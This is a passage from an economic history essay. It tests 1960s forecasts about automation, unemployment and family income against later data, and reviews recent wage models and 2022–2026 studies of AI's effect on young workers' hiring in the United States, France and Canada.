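But Leontief noted that a horse that owned stocks, bonds or land would have prospered long after it lost its job. He therefore saw the issue as how a country divides its income between people who sell their labor and people who own machines and land. He did not expect voters to let what happened to the horses happen to them, and he thought a negative income tax, if the country took it seriously, could by itself offset any loss in labor's share.

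Leontief did not address Simon's argument about why workers were not like horses, and he offered no evidence that machines were close to replacing people in general. The fable shows that higher spending can bring full employment only if employers still need human labor. The commission had taken that condition for granted, and it plainly held in 1966.

### Employment after 1964

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?*, unemployment averaged 5.2% in 1964, 4.5% in 1965, 3.8% in 1966 and 1967, 3.6% in 1968 and 3.5% in 1969. The memorandum had predicted that unemployment would keep rising unless the country changed its economic system. Instead, it fell by about a third in five years, although the system stayed in place and the number of computers in use grew every year.

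Congress passed a large tax cut in early 1964, and the United States began sending large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. Neither event had anything to do with machines. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress put unemployment at 5.4% just before the tax cut and at 4.1% at the end of 1965. About two-thirds of the total fall from 5.4% to 3.5% therefore came before most of the military buildup, although war orders had begun to lower unemployment by late 1965.

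The war accounts for much of the rest. Military spending raised demand, which supports Bell's argument just as a tax cut does. The draft, by contrast, took young men out of the civilian labor force without creating civilian jobs. The armed forces grew from about 2.7 million in 1965 to about 3.5 million in 1968, when the civilian labor force was about 79 million. Even if all 800,000 extra people would otherwise have been unemployed, the unemployment rate in 1968 would have been about 4.6%, still below that of 1964. The draft can therefore explain at most one percentage point of the fall.

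The commission had said that the country must never again show the world "wartime prosperity and peacetime unemployment," but unemployment rose to 5.9% in 1971, as the war wound down, and to 8.5% in 1975, a year for which the commission's projections had assumed 3%. Prices were also rising by about 9% a year, so the government could not restore full employment simply by spending more. Leontief's worry about inflation had proved well founded. Computers had little to do with the recession.

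Over the longer run, the prediction of mass joblessness failed. About 69 million American civilians had jobs in 1964 and about 161 million in 2024. The share of people aged 16 and over with a job rose from roughly 56% to 60%. Women account for the increase. About 39% of them were working or looking for work in 1964, and about 57% in 2024. The share for men fell from 81% to about 68% over the same period. The Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 16 years and over* gives a figure of 77.0% for men in 1981, so the decline has been gradual. Longer schooling and an older population explain part of it.

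Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% among those without a high school diploma. Many who lost factory jobs never worked again. Akst attributes the losses to some mixture of technology and trade, along with more competition for jobs from women and immigrants. The commission was right that displacement would fall on particular groups, but "temporary unemployment" understated what happened to these men.

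Almost everyone overestimated how much leisure Americans would gain. By the commission's figures, average working time had fallen by a quarter, from 2,662 hours a year in 1909 to 1,999 in 1964, and it expected a slow, irregular decline to continue at 0.3% to 0.4% a year. At that pace, the average would have dropped to about 1,600 hours by the early 2020s. The OECD's figure for 2023, which uses somewhat different methods, is about 1,800. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn predicted a four-day week and thirteen weeks of vacation. So far, Americans have not needed Heilbroner's remedy of sharply shorter hours to keep people employed. He allowed 50 to 75 years for demand to reach a ceiling, which puts the date between 2016 and 2041, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

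### Family incomes

Simon's income forecasts are easier to check. In his letter, he called $14,000 and $28,000 averages but did not say whether he meant means or medians. The mean is total income divided by the number of families, and a few very rich families can pull it up. The median is the income of the family in the middle. For 1966, FRED's *Mean Family Income in the United States* gives $8,395, and its *Median Family Income in the United States* gives $7,532. Simon's $14,000 is almost exactly twice the 1965 median of $6,957, which suggests that he meant the median, but the table shows both.

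The consumer price index rose from 32.4 in 1966 to 109.6 in 1986 and 201.6 in 2006, or 3.38 and 6.22 times its 1966 level. Dividing incomes from 1986 and 2006 by these multiples converts them into 1966 dollars.

| Year | Simon's forecast (1966 dollars) | Mean, current dollars | Mean, 1966 dollars | Median, current dollars | Median, 1966 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | – | 8,395 | 8,395 | 7,532 | 7,532 |
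| 1986 | 14,000 | 34,924 | 10,320 | 29,458 | 8,710 |
| 2006 | 28,000 | 77,315 | 12,430 | 58,407 | 9,390 |

Simon was too optimistic on either measure. In 2006 the mean was less than half of his forecast and the median about a third.

The choice of price index makes some difference, because the Census Bureau now uses indexes that show less inflation over these decades than the standard index does. In FRED's *Real Mean Family Income in the United States*, the 1963 mean of $6,998 becomes $60,120 in 2025 dollars, a multiplier of 8.6. The standard index would give a multiplier of about 10.5. Even if the whole difference had arisen before 1986, the mean would have been only about $12,600 in 1986 and $15,200 in 2006.

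Heilbroner's figure of $56,000 for 2025 was even further off, though he offered it to ridicule Simon's assumptions rather than as his own forecast. The figure is also slightly higher than those assumptions imply. Heilbroner gave the growth rate as 3% a year, but income has to grow 3.5% a year to double every twenty years. At 3%, an income of $28,000 in 2006 would reach about $49,000 in 2025. Median family income was about $106,000 in 2024, or about $11,000 in 1966 dollars. If the mean exceeded the median by the same proportion as in 2006, it was about $14,500 in 1966 dollars.

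Americans never reached the average incomes at which Heilbroner expected them to run out of things to buy, mainly because productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973. The memorandum had warned that machines would raise output per worker too fast for the economy to cope. For most of the next half century, output per worker rose more slowly than either the memorandum or Simon had predicted.

The gains also went disproportionately to families at the top. Mean family income was 11% above the median in 1966 and 32% above it in 2006. Both high salaries and income from property widened the gap, so this is not quite the division that Leontief had in mind. If the ratio of mean to median had stayed at its 1966 level, with the same mean, the median in 2006 would have been about $11,150 in 1966 dollars, almost a fifth more than it was.

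## Simon's argument tested against artificial intelligence, 1977 to 2026

Simon revised his lectures on computers and management in 1977. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nils Nilsson (1984), another artificial intelligence researcher, expected AI to "reduce drastically the need of human toil" and raised two objections to the usual reassurance that technology creates new jobs. He argued that new work does not help people if AI can do it too, and that when machines do more of the producing, the extra income may go to their owners instead of into wages.

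Comparative advantage answers the objection that machines could also do the new work. On Simon's account, people would still have jobs because machines are worth more elsewhere. The objection is stronger against his forecast for 1985, in which many people would maintain machines or design products, because he never explained why machines would be relatively worse at those tasks.

The objection about income is harder to answer, because a worker can have a comparative advantage and still earn very little. Nilsson was cheerful about this, because he thought most people would rather spend their time on something other than their jobs. He thought they feared losing those jobs for one economic and one psychological reason. The economic reason was that most people live on wages, as the *Triple Revolution* committee had already argued. Simon's answer was his wage equation, and economists have since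 worked out when it holds.

### Later work on wages and capital

In 2019 the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning published "Robot Arithmetic". Joshua Gans recognized the paper's main result in Simon's book. Caselli and Manning allowed for many goods and many kinds of worker, where Simon had assumed one of each, and they priced investment goods, such as machines, separately from consumer goods. Like Simon, they assumed that firms compete, that doubling every input doubles output, that labor is the only input in fixed supply, and that saving eventually brings the interest rate back to its old level.

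They found that new technology is then unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and that it raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in practice. The reasoning is close to Simon's. If every wage fell and capital cost no more than before, a firm that kept its old technique would have lower costs and the same selling price, so it would make a profit. Other firms would copy it, and they would all compete for workers until some wages rose again.

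This still allows wages to fall for most kinds of workers, as long as they rise for others. If translators could become electricians overnight, wages in the two jobs would move together. But retraining takes years, and some people never manage it.

Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo dropped the assumption about the interest rate in "Uneven Growth" (2022). In their model, households build up wealth, but some of them lose it or run it down. To sustain a larger total stock of capital, the remaining fortunes have to grow faster, which requires a higher return. Automation increases the demand for capital, so it raises the return permanently. Part of the gain from automation therefore goes to people who already own wealth, and wages can stagnate or fall.

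Simon had allowed that a scarcity of capital could lower wages, but he expected extra saving to end the scarcity. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo found no error in his algebra but disagreed with him about how much more people will save, over decades, when the return rises. Simon's conclusion mostly holds if a slightly higher return leads people to supply all the capital that firms want, but workers can end up worse off if people need a much higher return.

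Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, found a problem with saving itself. Let K be the amount of capital in the economy, w the wage, and θ the extent to which firms have automated. The effect of more capital on the wage has two parts:

dw/dK = ∂w/∂K + (∂w/∂θ)·(dθ/dK)

The first part, the effect with technology held fixed, is never negative under the usual assumptions, because workers produce more when they have more equipment. The second part is the effect of a change in technology. It is negative if plentiful capital leads firms to automate more and automation lowers wages, and it can then outweigh the first.

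In Acemoglu's model of a growing economy, wages still rise in the long run. But a higher saving rate leads to more automation, which lowers wages at first and slows their growth afterward. This result weakens Simon's argument even where saving responds strongly.

### Production without labor

All of these economies still need some labor. Simon forecast that machines would do any work a man can do, but he did not work out what his equation implies if machines can produce goods without human labor. The illustrative numbers below extend his equation to that case.

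Start with the original technique from the grain economy, which needs 0.5 hours of labor and 0.4 units of capital for each unit of output. At an interest rate of 5%, the wage is 1.16 units an hour. Now suppose someone invents a technique that needs no labor and 0.8 units of capital. At 5% interest, a unit costs 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 to make and sells for 1, so firms rush to adopt it. They don't need workers, so they don't bid up the wage. They compete only for capital, and the return on capital rises until the profit is gone:

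(1 + r) × 0.8 = 1, so r = 25%

Firms that still use the original technique must pay the same return on capital. Their capital now costs 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 per unit of output, which leaves 0.5 to pay for half an hour of work. The hourly wage therefore falls from 1.16 to 1.0. Everyone who accepts that wage can still find a job, because the original technique then costs the same as the new one.

More saving does not help. In Simon's economy, extra capital eventually runs short of workers to use it, so its return falls. Here, firms can put any amount of extra capital into the technique without labor and get the same 25%. The lower wage is therefore permanent, unless someone invents a better way to use workers. It also gets worse as the technique without labor improves:

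| Capital needed per unit without labor | Return on capital | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| No such technique | 5% | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 150% | 0 |

In the last row, the new technique needs no labor and no more capital than the original, so no firm will pay for labor. Before that point, comparative advantage keeps people employed, but at a wage that could be too low to live on, as Robert Theobald feared.

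The effect on workers depends heavily on whether they own capital. The original technique uses 0.8 units of capital for each hour of work. A worker who owned that much would earn 0.04 from it at 5% interest and 0.20 at 25%. This gain of 0.16 exactly offsets the loss in wages when the return first rises to 25%, and any further saving would make the worker richer. Leontief made the same point with his example of a horse that owned stocks and land.

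Restrepo studied a similar economy in "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. He distinguished bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a person, while labor's share of income approaches zero.

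The same rule sets wages in the grain economy. An hour of work and 0.8 units of capital produce 2 units of grain. Without the worker, a firm would need 1.6 units of capital to produce the same amount, so the hour of work saves it 0.8 units. At a return of 25%, that capital is worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 unit of grain, which is the hourly wage.

The labor share also behaves as Restrepo found. Suppose people can work 100 hours in total. With 80 units of capital, they earn 100 and the owners of capital earn 20, so the labor share is 83%. With 800 units, workers still earn 100 but owners earn 200, so the share is 33%. With 8,000 units it is about 5%, although wages have not fallen since the return on capital reached 25%.

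The wage can fall to zero in the grain economy but not in Restrepo's model. He assumed that the computing power needed to replace a person settles at a fixed amount, so a person's work always saves some computing power. In the table, the capital needed to replace a worker keeps shrinking while the worker gets no better at the job.

That last assumption is pessimistic. If AI also helped people do their own work, so that a unit took a quarter of an hour instead of half an hour, the wage would be 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.0 even with a 25% return on capital. The grain economy also leaves out land, energy and minerals. If machines needed one of these and it was scarce, the return on capital would eventually fall as capital accumulated, but much of the gain could go to the owners of the land or mines instead of to workers.

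Wages depend less on whether people or machines have the advantage in a given job than on how cheaply a firm can produce without any workers, including when it makes more machines.

### Young workers in the United States and France

The largest body of American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

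They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. This is evidence against reviving the memorandum's claim that machines are already breaking the link between jobs and incomes.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

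Most of the shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young people left or lost their jobs. Donald Michael had predicted this in 1962. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

The results fit Simon's wage equation less well. In his model everyone has a job and wages adjust, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the change in employment, not in base pay. Their result covers less than four years, and base pay excludes bonuses and shares. Simon was writing about the long run, when young people who cannot become programmers have had time to enter other occupations.

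Critics disputed the findings as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The gap persists when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations were visible before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys.

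Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that their estimates have become more sensitive to how they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. They describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. The education result could mean that the market for graduates is weak for some other reason, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college.

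*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in permanent contracts. It covers hires and departures in more than 1,500 occupations from January 2019 to March 2026. The researchers had a language model rate how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Translators, journalists and financial analysts were among the most exposed to AI.

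According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI after November 2022, against 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reported that the gap narrows with age.

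But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, a firm needs fewer recruits to stay the same size, so part of the drop in hiring may not be a loss of jobs. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

The French records give some support to both sides of the 1960s argument over hiring. They show a large drop in hiring, a kind of change that Daniel Bell's survey of federal employees could not have detected. But so far they also fit Bell's broader view that jobs were holding up.

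Genre and Parpais reported on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, in which two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but not to lower their selling prices significantly. Workers can share in higher productivity through lower prices or higher wages. If prices do not fall, they will benefit only if competition pushes up wages, as Simon said it would.

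### Canada and the role of demand

The Canadian evidence is more favorable to the 1960s economists who blamed weak demand. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) compared occupations by their exposure to AI and by how far AI complements their workers. Employment generally grew in all groups from November 2022 to December 2025. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends reflected AI, adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States.

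Canadian firms have been hiring less since the release of ChatGPT, but Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that hiring has fallen regardless of how exposed the jobs are to AI. Nearly 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring.

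Weak demand would produce a general fall in hiring. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen much more in jobs exposed to AI than in others, as it did in France. But Canada may be at an earlier stage, or the trade dispute may be large enough to hide a small effect of AI.

There is one sign of structural unemployment, the Bank of Canada's finding that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI were having increasing difficulty finding work. This fits the 1966 commission's distinction between who loses a job and how many people are out of work.

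### Customer service and Heilbroner's forecast

Robert Heilbroner expected machines to move into services as they had into farms and factories. Customer service is a good test of this because so much of the work is talking and typing. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, used the ADP data to compare employment among customer service representatives of different ages from 2021 to 2026. Employment again fell among younger workers, while it was fairly stable or still growing among older ones.

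This only partly fits Heilbroner's forecast. If machines were displacing service workers as tractors displaced farmhands, older representatives should eventually lose their jobs too, but their employment has held up so far.

Heilbroner also asked whether displaced service workers would find other services to perform. Counts of the people in one occupation do not show whether this happens, because they leave out those who went elsewhere. Young people who miss out on customer service jobs may find work in other services, as Simon expected. But they may have to accept lower pay, like his stenographers, and some of those jobs may be just as exposed to AI.

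### The comparison with earlier machines

In June 2026, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and noted that it had caused similar unease, with 62% of French people thinking it puts jobs at risk. The Treasury said that AI can replace workers whose tasks firms can automate, but can also raise productivity and so increase the demand for labor. It concluded that studies could not yet determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest, although finance and information technology had seen the first layoffs attributable to it.

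Waiting for more data is reasonable, but the historical record alone will not settle the matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that in earlier waves of innovation, "the generality of human capability led to continued employment and rising real wages." Simon also counted the brain's flexibility among people's main advantages. Earlier machines lacked this flexibility. When farms needed fewer tractors, nobody could use the spare ones for typing, but a firm can move a general-purpose AI system from translation to bookkeeping as easily as it can move a person, and often more quickly.
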